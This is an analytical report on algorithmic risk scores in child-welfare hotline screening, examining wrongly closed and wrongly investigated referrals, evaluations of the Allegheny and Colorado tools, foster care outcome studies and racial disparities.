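For some children, the neglect or abuse continues. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes an 8-year-old who weighed 22 pounds when first responders found her in November 2023. She nearly died. A year earlier, state staff had screened out a report that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly.

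It is harder to establish how often such cases occur. The figures below describe screening in general, and none shows that an algorithm caused a death or injury.

The broadest figure is the calculation by Grimon and Mills that most first-time confirmed victims in California investigations between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated. It would be easy to conclude that most screened-out children are victims, but these are two different shares:

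share of victims with an earlier closed report = victims with a closed report ÷ all first-time victims

share of closed reports that precede a finding = victims with a closed report ÷ all children with a closed report

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 first-time victims had an earlier closed report, and 120,000 children in all had one. Then 60% of the victims had an earlier closed report, but 5% of the children with a closed report were later found to be victims. These numbers are invented, but they show that agencies could miss most victims at the first report even if nearly all the children they screen out are never found to be victims. The California figure also doesn't show that the earlier decisions were wrong, because the maltreatment may have started later. It would help to know what share of children whose investigations confirmed nothing also had an earlier closed report. If that share were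 just as high, an earlier closure would be of little use in predicting who becomes a victim.

Kentucky legislators asked for a limited study of the state's screening in December 2025, and the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission adopted it on October 8, 2026. The state's hotline uses a Structured Decision Making form, which turns staff answers into a recommendation, instead of a forecast like Allegheny's. According to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), a secondhand account, the study found that the state investigated 58,778 reports in 2025 and left more than 61,000 uninvestigated. Of those left uninvestigated, 33,827 did not meet the criteria, and staff marked 27,695 as needing resources. Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025) gives a much lower count of nearly 55,000 reports in 2024–2025,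 less than half the study's total.

The figures on severe cases come from an independent panel of doctors, judges, police and others that reviews deaths and near-deaths from suspected maltreatment. Focal News reports that the panel's cases involving a child with an earlier screened-out report numbered 33 in 2021, 74 in 2022, 61 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 63 in 2025. *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (Ladd, 2026) also reports dozens every year. *Kentucky children keep dying in ‘preventable’ drug overdoses* (Ladd, 2026) reports that the panel reviewed 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths in fiscal 2024. If the count of 79 covers the same year, about a third of those cases involved a child with an earlier screened-out report.

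Some of those reports may have had little to do with what happened later. In 98 of the cases from fiscal 2024, a child had swallowed or overdosed on a dangerous substance, most often cannabis products, and investigating an earlier complaint about something else might not have revealed the danger. A visit doesn't guarantee protection either. Focal News describes a five-month-old who died in May 2022 while sharing a bed with relatives. Months earlier, staff had screened out a report about her great-uncle's mental stability. A caseworker visited the home a month before the death and judged the baby's sleeping arrangements "appropriate".

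An agency that received an earlier report about a family did not necessarily screen it out. In Connecticut, 62 children died and 17 nearly died in cases of suspected maltreatment between January 2025 and May 2026, according to Connecticut Public's *DCF says it learns from child deaths in CT* (2026). The state's child-welfare agency had received earlier reports about the households of 29 of these 79 children, but it had accepted many of those reports, including 62 about one 16-year-old who died of an overdose. Kelley Fong, a sociologist who has studied the state's system, told the outlet that understanding such cases can also require looking at health care, drug treatment and homelessness services.

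Comparing death rates is also difficult because children who die young often differ from other children at birth. *Association of Child Maltreatment With Risk of Death During Childhood*, a study of 606,665 children in South Australia, compared the 1,635 who died before the age of 16 with 8,175 who had not. Of those who died, 20.3% had still been in hospital 28 days after birth, compared with 1.9% of the comparison group. Their mothers were also more often under 21. A frail baby with a young mother may be more likely both to be reported and to die of natural causes. If so, an unadjusted link between reports and deaths would overstate the role of maltreatment.

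### Why no death after a low score is on record

There appears to be no public record of a child who died or was seriously injured after a hotline algorithm gave the referral a low score and staff closed it. The closest evidence comes from Allegheny, where the tool's designers checked referrals that preceded a child's death or critical injury. Half of the available scores were below 15, but the designers calculated them afterwards, and no screener had seen them.

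The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Few hotlines use such scores, and the worst outcomes are rare. Cases are also hard to trace because family court hearings are closed and the records sealed (Medical Xpress, 2022, in an article on the Allegheny tool). When reporters asked Kentucky's agency about two girls whom a worker had allegedly sent home to further abuse, the agency cited a state law that bars it from giving such records to the media (WCPO, *Kentucky responds after girls allegedly sent home, abused again*). An Indiana state senator who asked about two children's deaths received a similar answer. She then sponsored a law, in force since March 2026, that requires Indiana's agency to disclose the reports it had received and the actions it took. A journalist could use that information to find a wrong screen-out, but would also need the score to connect it to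 an algorithm.

Official reviewers have also had trouble getting access to case records. Kentucky's external review panel gained the right to access the agency's case-management system only through a 2026 law. Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Kentucky Child Fatality And Near Fatality External Review Panel 2026 Update* (2026) warns that using this right may be difficult, because others have struggled to get into the same system. The ombudsman for the Cabinet for Health and Family Services at first had no access after moving to the state auditor's office in July 2024, and gained it only after discussions through September and mediation between the two agencies.

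Even a reviewer who had the score would need to confirm that it was the one the screener saw, because rerunning the model later may produce a different score. The reviewer would then have to judge whether the screener would have investigated without the low score. Many places that don't use a score close half of all referrals, so a death after a low score and a closed referral wouldn't show that the score led to the closure.

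Comparisons of large groups avoid some of these difficulties. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) compares about 31,000 children referred before the first version of the tool with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* quotes the evaluation's conclusion that the tool "may have slightly decreased accuracy for children screened-out". The second period falls entirely within the two and a half years when false zeros were lowering many scores. The false zeros may explain any decrease, but so may the policy changes the county made alongside the tool.

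The Colorado trial was more reassuring about low-scoring Black children. Teams with access to the tool investigated them at significantly lower rates than teams without it, and Grimon and Mills found no detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the trial could have missed a real increase.

### The case for closing most referrals

Defenders of screening can reply that most screened-out children come to no known harm, and Kentucky's figures support this. The state screened out about 45,000 reports a year between 2019 and 2024. Even if each of the 79 children in the 2024 count had been the subject of five screened-out reports, fewer than 1 in 100 such reports would have preceded a death or near-death that the panel reviewed.

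Investigating more families would also mean investigating many in which workers find no maltreatment. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4*, a newsletter summary of public records from Project Milk Carton, reports that agencies nationwide accepted 47.1% of referrals in 2024 and found about one in six children in accepted reports to be victims. Missouri accepted 73.4% and confirmed maltreatment for about one child in 21. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most Missouri families went through an assessment that does not determine whether maltreatment occurred. Kentucky Youth Advocates cite low acceptance and confirmation rates in arguing that heavy reporting has harmed families and has not kept children safe.

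Staff time is limited as well. If Kentucky had investigated every report in 2025, its investigators would have had about twice as many to investigate. Their average caseload in June 2026 was 30, above the state's legal limit of 25. With more cases each, workers would have less time for the children in greatest danger. But a staff shortage can also distort screening. The Kentucky panel warned in 2016 that screening out reports "may also serve to control workload" and could leave children at risk.

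These are good reasons not to investigate everyone, but they don't justify accepting a low score without asking what it is based on, because "no known harm" includes children whom nobody has seen since the call. The extra checks in the infant example take little time by comparison. Allegheny County receives about 14,000 allegations a year and closes around half. If 5% of the closed referrals concerned a baby with almost no records (a guess for illustration), spending 20 more minutes on each would take about 117 hours a year, or roughly three weeks of one screener's time.

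## When a screener agrees with a score that is too high

Screening in a referral starts a series of further decisions, whereas closing it usually ends the agency's contact with the family. Officials who never saw the score can still stop the process, so a wrongly high score can lead to a child's removal only if several people let the case proceed. The first harm is the investigation itself, which usually reaches the family within days.

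### Who can still stop the process

Gerchick and colleagues point out that in Allegheny County, only a supervisor can override a high-risk alert. Both the screener and the supervisor have seen the alert. When the first version of the tool showed flags on some referrals by mistake, staff still sent 57% of those referrals for investigation.

The investigator handles the case next and does not see the score. In the trial county that Grimon and Mills studied, the tool was also available only during screening. Investigators there visit the home and speak to the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the people who made the report. They then decide whether to confirm any allegation and whether to recommend services or, in extreme cases, removing the child.

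Michigan has no computed score like Allegheny's in this process, but its rules show how far an investigation can go. In Gross and Baron (2022), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, a study of foster care in the state, the outcome depends on both the evidence and the risk. As Gross and Baron describe the procedure, an investigator must start within 24 hours, meet the child within 72 and finish within 30 days. If the evidence supports the allegation, the answers to a 22-question form determine what happens next:

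- At low risk, the investigator refers the family to community services such as food pantries, and the agency doesn't follow up.
- At high risk, the family also receives targeted services such as drug treatment or parenting classes.
- At especially high risk, the investigator must ask a court to remove the child.

Some of the questions are subjective, and Gross and Baron cite interviews suggesting that investigators often adjust their answers to get the result they expect. So even an investigator who never saw the hotline score may reach a conclusion first and then fill in the form to match.

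A judge usually has the final say on removing a child, although investigators can act first in an emergency. The court is not always a strong check. In Rhode Island, child-welfare staff told researchers that the family court typically follows the investigator's recommendation. In Michigan investigations that led to foster care, the median time from the start of the investigation to placement was only 10 days.

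The table sets out the stages under Allegheny County's rules.

| Stage | Who can stop the process | Do they see the score? |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening** | The supervisor, usually on the screener's recommendation | Yes, or an alert in its place |
| **Home visit** | The investigator, by finding no reason to open a case | No |
| **Services** | The caseworker, or the parents if the services are voluntary | No |
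| **Removal** | The caseworker, by not seeking it, or the judge, by refusing it | The caseworker does not, so the score should not reach the judge through the caseworker's evidence |

Most investigations end well before the stage in the last row. In the Michigan study, only 2% ended in placement, partly because the study left out preschool children, sexual abuse cases and families investigated in the previous year. In Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2014, 13% of screened-in children entered foster care within two years.

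### How a number becomes part of the family's record

A score of 19 is only a forecast until the screener and supervisor agree with it and officially decide to send an investigator to the house. The parents face that decision without seeing the score.

Withholding the score keeps it from influencing the investigator directly, but the investigator still knows that two colleagues thought the report deserved a visit. If both just accepted the alert, the investigator may mistake one calculation for two independent judgements. This is an inference, since no study seems to have measured how investigators interpret a decision to screen in. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) does treat screeners and investigators as two linked sets of decision-makers, and examines how racial gaps from one stage carry over into the next.

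The investigation also leaves a record that can raise the family's later scores. New York City's model counts a family's past involvement with the agency even when investigators found no abuse or neglect, according to Defector. Suppose a model adds one point for every past investigation. A family whose correct score is 16 wrongly receives a 19, and an investigator visits and finds no abuse or neglect. When somebody reports the family again, its correct score is 17, one point short of the high-risk range, although nothing in the home has changed.

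In real models, a past investigation might add a lot to one family's score and nothing to another's, depending on what else the model counts. Agencies can also limit the effect of past investigations by deleting old records. Rhode Island removes records of unconfirmed allegations after a set period, so they cannot affect later decisions.

A new report may also bring back the same investigator. Michigan usually assigns a family to its previous investigator if the last report was recent, and Illinois tried something similar in the 1990s. An investigator who found nothing last time can quickly recognise another groundless report, but one who formed a poor impression of the parents may be harder to persuade.

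### Harms from the investigation itself

Gerchick and colleagues describe a hypothetical visit from a parent's perspective. A worker demands to come in without a warrant, searches the cupboards and fridge, and asks to examine and photograph the children undressed, without the parent in the room. Many visits will be less intrusive, but parents who fear losing their children may feel unable to refuse any of these requests.

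The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a US research institute, says contact with the child-welfare system may also cause children stress, fear or confusion, even when the agency confirms no abuse or neglect. It is much less clear how many children react this way, or for how long.

Some researchers dispute the assumption that investigations do more harm than good. An opinion column from Independent Women (2025), an advocacy group that opposes diverting cases away from investigation, says that a working paper by researchers at two universities and Allegheny County's Department of Human Services casts doubt on the idea that investigations harm families. Williams, writing on a homeschooling website, quotes a working paper, possibly the same one, that found a six-percentage-point fall in injuries. The paper's explanation is that parents may take more care while the agency is watching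 and could remove the child. According to Williams, the protection lasts only for the two months or so of the investigation, and the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

Even if that result is right, it is an average, and families with wrongly high scores probably include many children who were never going to be injured and so can't benefit from the protection. Injury figures also don't show whether a child was frightened.

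Parents might also avoid doctors, drug treatment or public benefits because they fear being reported or fear that using public services will raise their score. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often a risk score has this effect. Many families don't know that Allegheny County uses the tool, so probably few avoid services because of the score itself, though they may still fear the agency. However, an earlier study by Grimon, cited by the economist Helénsdotter, found that mothers were more likely to take up mental health and drug treatment after the agency opened a case.

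Every needless investigation also takes time from other children, but nobody appears to have measured how much of that time is lost to wrong scores. Mistaken flags alone probably took up little of Allegheny County investigators' time. The reanalysis of the faulty scores found 41 mistaken flags over about 17 months, so even if all had led to investigations, there would have been only two or three a month. Wrongly high scores without a flag were far more common, though most were off by only a few points. The harm to other children would be greater in an agency whose investigators already have more cases than they can handle.

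### Whether placement harms children

If a needless investigation ends in foster care, the harm depends partly on what placement does to the child. Comparing foster children with other children can't answer this, because agencies tend to remove children from more dangerous homes. Economists have looked instead at investigators who receive cases in rotation. Some investigators are stricter than others, so chance partly determines which children enter foster care. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

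effect of placement = (average outcome with strict investigators − average outcome with lenient investigators) ÷ (placement rate with strict investigators − placement rate with lenient investigators)

Suppose strict investigators place 8% of the children they investigate and lenient ones place 3%, and that 12% of all the children investigated by the strict group are later arrested, compared with 11% for the lenient group. The one-point difference must come from the five in every 100 children whose placement depended on who took the case. For those children, placement raised the chance of arrest by 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percentage points.

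Researchers call children *marginal* when officials might have decided either way about them. The method doesn't measure the effect on children in such obvious danger that every investigator would remove them, or on children so clearly safe that none would.

*Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle 2007) applied the method to Illinois children from families on welfare who were aged 5 to 15 when first investigated. Among 15,039 children in the Chicago area, Doyle estimated that placement raised a marginal child's chance of coming before the juvenile court by 35 percentage points, about twice the whole sample's average rate of 17%. He also estimated that placement cut later earnings by $1,296 a quarter, more than the sample's average of $1,044. Estimates this large are hard to take literally, and Doyle urged caution because they were imprecise. He concluded that large benefits from placement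 were unlikely for these children. A companion paper, *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle 2007), found lower adult arrest rates among marginal children who stayed at home.

In one test, Doyle used the children's characteristics to predict who would enter foster care, much as a risk score does, and divided the sample in half by that prediction. In the half less likely to be placed, placement raised delinquency by about 70 percentage points. In the other half, the estimate was about 17 points and could have been due to chance. This suggests that placement may do more harm to children whose correct scores would be low. But his employment results did not show the same pattern, and a separate test based on investigators' strictness suggested that the children whom only the strictest investigators would remove suffered less.

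Gross and Baron reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Michigan. They studied 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. For marginal children, placement cut the chance of being the alleged victim in a later investigation by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5%. School attendance rose by about 10 days a year. Maths scores rose by 0.36 of a standard deviation, though that result was only weakly significant. The gains appeared three to five years after placement, when most of the children were back with their parents, so the researchers think the parents had improved. Their follow-up, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline* (Baron and Gross, 2022), also used Michigan data. According to its abstract, placement substantially reduced adult arrests, convictions and imprisonment.

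Younger children may respond differently. In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2022) studied children in Rhode Island whose first investigation came before the age of six. Removal raised girls' test scores by an estimated 1.37 standard deviations, a very large effect for any intervention. It had no detectable effect on boys' scores, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large benefits or harms. The researchers found no statistically significant effects for children aged six or over.

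Gross and Baron criticise the Rhode Island study because it includes only confirmed allegations. The investigator who recommends placement also decides whether to confirm an allegation, so strict and lenient investigators may confirm different kinds of cases. When Gross and Baron limited their own data to confirmed allegations, their estimates became much smaller. Bald and colleagues checked for this problem in the few unconfirmed records the state still had and found no clear sign of it.

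The most alarming results come from Sweden. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) used differences between judges, who also receive cases in rotation, to study 26,579 cases in which the parents or the child opposed removal. Among marginal children, removal raised the risk of dying by the year they turned 19 by 6.8 percentage points, from an estimated 1.8% for similar children who stayed at home. Most of the increase came from suicides while the children were in care. Reviews of deaths from unnatural causes found that poor care had contributed to more than half, for example through long breaks in psychiatric treatment.

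About half of the children in the Swedish sample were engaging in crime or other destructive behaviour, so many were in a very different situation from a young child whose neighbour calls a hotline. In *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), a University of Gothenburg news release, Helénsdotter warns against concluding that courts should stop ordering care. She adds that voluntary placements could have very different effects.

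The findings don't necessarily contradict each other. At the time, foster children in Illinois stayed in care longer than those in any other state and moved between homes more often than those in almost any other. Gross and Baron think this is a likely reason for the difference from Michigan, where the children they studied spent an average of 19 months in care. Helénsdotter points to a weakness in the American method. A strict investigator may also arrange different services or call the police, either of which could affect the child separately from placement. Swedish judges decide only whether to remove a child, but they see only cases in which local officials have already asked for removal.

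None of the studies followed a child from a wrong risk score to foster care. If a high score sends an investigator to an obviously safe home, the child should never become a marginal case for removal. The danger is greater when the old records that raised the score also influence the investigator. For example, a parent's past drug treatment might raise the score and later make the investigator more likely to favor removal, even though the investigator never saw the score.

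### Families about whom agencies hold more data

A family is over-scored if it scores higher than another family whose children are in equal danger. Gerchick and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen to people who have more contact with public agencies, because the county's databases hold little about everyone else.

Suppose two fathers are accused of neglect. Both have had the same treatment for depression, and their children are equally safe. One used a public service and the other paid a private therapist, so only the first father's treatment appears in the county's data. If that record adds three points, the largest increase the auditors found, the first family scores 18 and the second 15, and the software recommends an investigation only for the first. Checking the first family's file won't help the screener, because everything in it is true and the missing information is about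 the second family.

Disabled parents can receive too high a score in this way if they use public services for their disability. HRDAG gives the example of people who used county mental health programmes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A health record could also contain real information about danger to a child. The dispute is over whether the record adds enough information to justify the higher score.

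Poverty can raise both the number of reports and the amount of data about a family. CBPP notes that people may report a family for neglect because the parents can't afford enough food, suitable childcare or better housing. Defector reports that New York City's model includes the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs. The second item covers both parents who refuse to feed a child and parents who have run out of money, although the two groups need different responses.

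Other records can raise scores unequally by race. The auditors cite research that found Black girls in Allegheny County were 10 times as likely as white girls to enter the juvenile justice system, and Black boys seven times as likely as white boys. The auditors also found that larger households were more likely to include someone with a jail, probation or behavioural health record. However, a record of public benefits lowered the score for many families.

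The Allegheny County Department of Human Services did not answer the auditors, but it says on its web page that the score supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it. It also cites an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The department doesn't discuss the complaints about disability on the page. Citing the tool's accuracy does not answer them, because a tool can be more accurate on average and still give one group scores that are too high.

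### The Justice Department's inquiry

In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department had been examining whether the Allegheny tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). People had filed several civil rights complaints with the federal government the previous autumn. Two sources said that lawyers in the department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to file formal complaints (WESA, 2023). A department spokesman declined to comment (Beaver County Radio).

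The department does not appear to have announced a finding, a settlement or a decision to close the matter, so its status in October 2026 is unclear. The county still uses the tool, but that does not mean the department cleared it. HRDAG says the ACLU's audit began after the department became concerned, but according to the auditors' own account, they requested data about two years before they published in 2023, which would be earlier than the complaints.

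### Comparing the two mistakes

Screeners who worry only about missing a child in danger will investigate too readily, and those who worry only about intruding on families will close too many referrals. The two mistakes differ in several ways that affect how serious they are:

| | Wrong screen-in | Wrong screen-out |
|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the harm** | Parents and children in the investigated family, and other children who wait longer for help | Mainly the child left in danger, and sometimes siblings |
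| **How soon it shows** | The visit comes within days, but harm from placement may take years to appear | Often only after another report or an injury, and sometimes never |
| **Whether anyone can reverse it** | An investigator can close the case, but the record may remain and a placement may become permanent | Another report can bring an investigator, but nobody can undo a death or a lasting injury |
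| **Who can contest it** | Parents can dispute the allegation and, if it gets that far, oppose removal in court, but they can't see the score | The caller can report again, but the child usually doesn't know about the decision |

Agencies can detect wrong screen-ins more easily than wrong screen-outs because an investigator reports back. The average investigation in the Rhode Island study lasted about 22 days. In Michigan, investigators left three-quarters of reports unconfirmed in 2016. An unconfirmed report doesn't prove that the child was safe, but it gives the agency more evidence than a referral closed without a visit. Agencies can also more easily count investigations that found nothing than children they missed, which can distort the debate.

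In Michigan, 47% of the children who left foster care returned to their parents, while 34% left through adoption or a transfer of legal guardianship. Some of those children would have been in serious danger at home. But if the original allegation was mistaken, the correction may come too late to reunite the family. Even a child who returns home may have had to adjust to several new households, since 60% of Michigan's foster children lived in more than one placement.

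A simple calculation shows why people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to investigate. Let *p* be the chance that a visit would prevent serious harm, *B* the benefit of a visit that does so, and *C* the cost of a visit that does not. An investigation is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If preventing one case of serious harm is worth 20 needless visits, *B* is 20 times *C*, and staff should investigate when *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If it is worth four needless visits, the threshold is 20%. A family with a true chance of 3% should be left alone in both cases, but a wrong score that makes the chance look like 10% would make a visit seem justified at the 4.8% threshold. A risk score does not give *p* directly, because a model that predicts placement does not estimate how much harm a visit would prevent.

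The values of *B* and *C* also vary between families. A brief visit to a safe home does much less harm than leaving a baby with someone who is injuring him. But if staff wrongly investigate a troubled teenager and a court sends him to a badly run institution, he may suffer more than a child whose referral was closed and whose family soon solved the problem.

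## Whether human review improves decisions, and which arrangements help

The strongest evidence that people make better decisions with a risk score comes from the Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills ran from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, showed screening teams the scores for only one group, and used hospital records to compare the children's outcomes.

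### The Colorado trial

About 170 workers took part, mostly in teams of four to six. After a team had heard the caller's full account, one member, typically the supervisor, looked up the referral in the software. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child if the family was in the intervention group, and no score if it was in the control group. The team then discussed the referral until everyone agreed on a decision. Families that were reported again stayed in their original group, so teams almost never saw a score for a control family.

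The model predicted placement within two years, mainly from the family's earlier contact with child welfare, and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to check the score, but workers could ignore it without consequences, and the software did not recommend a decision. The teams' notes mention the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Children in the control group later had about 17 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with about 13 in the intervention group, a 21% reduction (*p* = 0.068). The researchers had chosen six types of hospital visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. All six were less common in the intervention group, although none of the individual differences met the usual 0.05 threshold.

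The average of the six, which Grimon and Mills call a harm index, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046), but they had not specified in advance how they would combine the six. When they counted visits instead, visits fell by 13% (*p* = 0.10). The tool also seemed to prevent extreme outcomes. About 1.5% of control children were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% of the others. That result is statistically strong, but it comes from a difference of about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

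Teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they could see a score, so any benefit must have come from choosing different families. Two findings support this explanation. When teams had seen a score, the children whose referrals they closed suffered less harm later. Caseworkers also found injuries on about 11% of the children investigated when teams could see the score, compared with 6% when they could not. The caseworkers did not see the scores, so the scores are unlikely to have made them search harder.

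The trial found no clear change in later reports or removals, though it was too small to detect even a large change in removals. It is also not fully independent, because Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the model, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial. The hospital data are a useful safeguard because neither the developers nor the child-welfare agency produced them.

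### Why better outcomes do not show that workers caught errors

Grimon and Mills compared teams that had a score with teams that had none. They did not compare accurate scores with wrong ones, and nobody checked which of the displayed scores were wrong. Decisions can improve on average even if staff accept more wrong scores than they reject.

Imagine 100 referrals, 10 of which would receive a wrong score. Teams working without scores misjudge 18 of the other 90 and 2 of the 10. Once they have scores, they misjudge only 8 of the 90, but wrong scores mislead them in 6 of the 10:

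without scores: 18 + 2 = 20 wrong decisions

with scores: 8 + 6 = 14 wrong decisions

A trial of this imaginary tool would find a clear benefit, although mistakes tripled among the families with wrong scores.

The real teams do not seem to have followed the scores closely. In both groups, high-scoring families were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones. A team that closed a referral with a score of 19 may not have been correcting an error, because state law required some investigations whatever the family's history and ruled out others. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another visit may have done little good.

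A better explanation is that the score spared teams some of the work of summarising a long history, so they could give more attention to the new report. Almost all the benefits came in complicated referrals, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or whose notes included words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any prominent reminder of a family's history might have helped, whatever number it showed. But for 11% of the children in the intervention group, workers tried to open the score and the software failed to display it. Those children did no better than the control group, which suggests that opening the software was not enough to help.

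### Would the tool have done as well alone?

The trial could not include a group in which software made the decisions, because that would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead. They ranked the control children by score and supposed that the agency would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. They then compared those imaginary decisions with the real ones:

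| | Model would investigate | Model would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, assuming that closing the referral would have done no harm |
| **Team closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit from the actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

For children in the bottom-left cell, the calculation was:

estimated harm = max(*y* − *R*, *h*)

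Here *y* is the child's actual score on the harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit of a visit, and *h* is the score of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If *y* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. A child who never went to hospital already scores *h*, so a visit cannot improve that score. Nobody knows the true value of *R*, so the researchers tried a range.

The top-right cell favours the model, because some of the visits it would have cancelled presumably protected a child. Even so, the model alone did slightly worse than teams with a score unless a visit was assumed to reduce harm by at least one standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. With larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well.

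Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the tool together would outperform automation. But the difference between the teams and this best case for the model was never statistically significant, so a safer conclusion is that the teams probably did at least as well. The finding also applies only to this model. A hypothetical rule that selected the children who later suffered the most harm would have beaten the teams if visits were effective enough, so a much better model might too.

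Their other method tested whether teams should have followed the score a little more closely. A rule requiring investigations at the highest scores would affect high-scoring children whose referrals staff currently close. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals were closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams without scores, but it would have had much less to correct among teams with them. The difference between the groups had a *p*-value of 0.07, and it does not measure how much harm an investigation would have prevented.

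Following the model alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than staff investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Showing staff the score appeared to narrow racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in harm by 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, which Grimon and Mills traced to a problem in how their statistical software handled the calculation.

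### Evidence from Douglas County and Allegheny County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a similar trial in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, teams with access to scores spent slightly less time discussing each referral, and investigation rates changed somewhat. The trial was too small to show whether children were safer, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. Its design was also less suited to that question because the county randomly chose which teams had access each day. A family's score could be hidden for one report and visible for the next, so families with repeated reports were more likely to have a visible score at some point, and the two groups became harder to compare over time.

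Allegheny County did not randomize access to its tool. It commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University, in which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared decisions before and after the launch. They used two measures of accuracy:

screen-in accuracy = screened-in children with further action or another report within 60 days ÷ all screened-in children

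screen-out accuracy = screened-out children with no other report within 60 days ÷ all screened-out children

"Further action" means that the agency opened or reopened a case, or connected the referral to a case that was already open. The results were mixed:

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen-in accuracy, all children** | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| **Screen-in accuracy, white children** | 39.3% | 46.4% |
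| **Screen-in accuracy, Black children** | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| **Screen-out accuracy, all children** | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| **Share of children screened in** | 48.2% | 46.2% |

After adjusting for changes in the families reported, the researchers estimated that the county investigated about 24 more children a month "accurately" and closed referrals for about 11 more "inaccurately", though the second figure could be due to chance. Screen-in accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points at the launch, but the improvement then appeared to shrink.

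These measures are only loosely related to whether a decision protected a child. If an investigator finds nothing and a neighbour reports the family again a month later, the original screen-in counts as accurate, even if both reports were groundless. A screen-out also counts as accurate if abuse continues unreported for 60 days. Neither measure shows what share of endangered children screeners missed.

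When the tool launched, the county also changed its rules on home visits. Staff previously had to visit households with a child under 7 before closing a referral, unless they already planned to investigate. The county lowered the age limit to 4 but added visits for some other families, including those with four or more uninvestigated referrals in two years. The decline in screen-out accuracy was largest among children aged 4 to 6, the group that lost the automatic visit. The software fault also affected scores the whole time the tool was in use, so the evaluation can't show how well staff would have done with correctly calculated scores.

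### Racial gaps in investigations

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool's launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Among referrals with the same risk score, the gap was 6 points. Afterward, the overall gap narrowed by 3.3 points and the gap at equal scores by 3.1.

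The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To rule out other causes, the researchers used referrals that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group, since the tool could not affect those decisions, and found a similar result. Investigators never saw the score, so the tool most likely narrowed the gap by changing which families they visited.

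The changes were concentrated among high-scoring referrals, for which the software made an investigation the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer missed cases and fewer needless investigations for both Black and white children. They identified these errors by later removals, which depend partly on the decision to investigate, so the findings are weaker evidence about safety than hospital records would be. In a draft of the paper, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) disclosed that the county had contracted two of them to build the tool, but said it had not commissioned the analysis.

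A separate group, Cheng and colleagues, compared the county's real decisions between 2016 and 2018 with what the tool would have decided alone. In April 2022, county staff told them that the data identified some children incorrectly and recommended a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

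| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| **Children scored after the launch** | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| **Black-white gap in investigations, model alone** | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| **Black-white gap in investigations, workers with the model** | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| **Accuracy, model alone** | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| **Accuracy, workers with the model** | 46.5% | 50.4% |

After the correction, the finding about race still held, but the finding about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether workers or the model are more accurate. They also question the comparison itself, because it judges workers by the outcomes the model predicts, while many workers are trying to assess something else.

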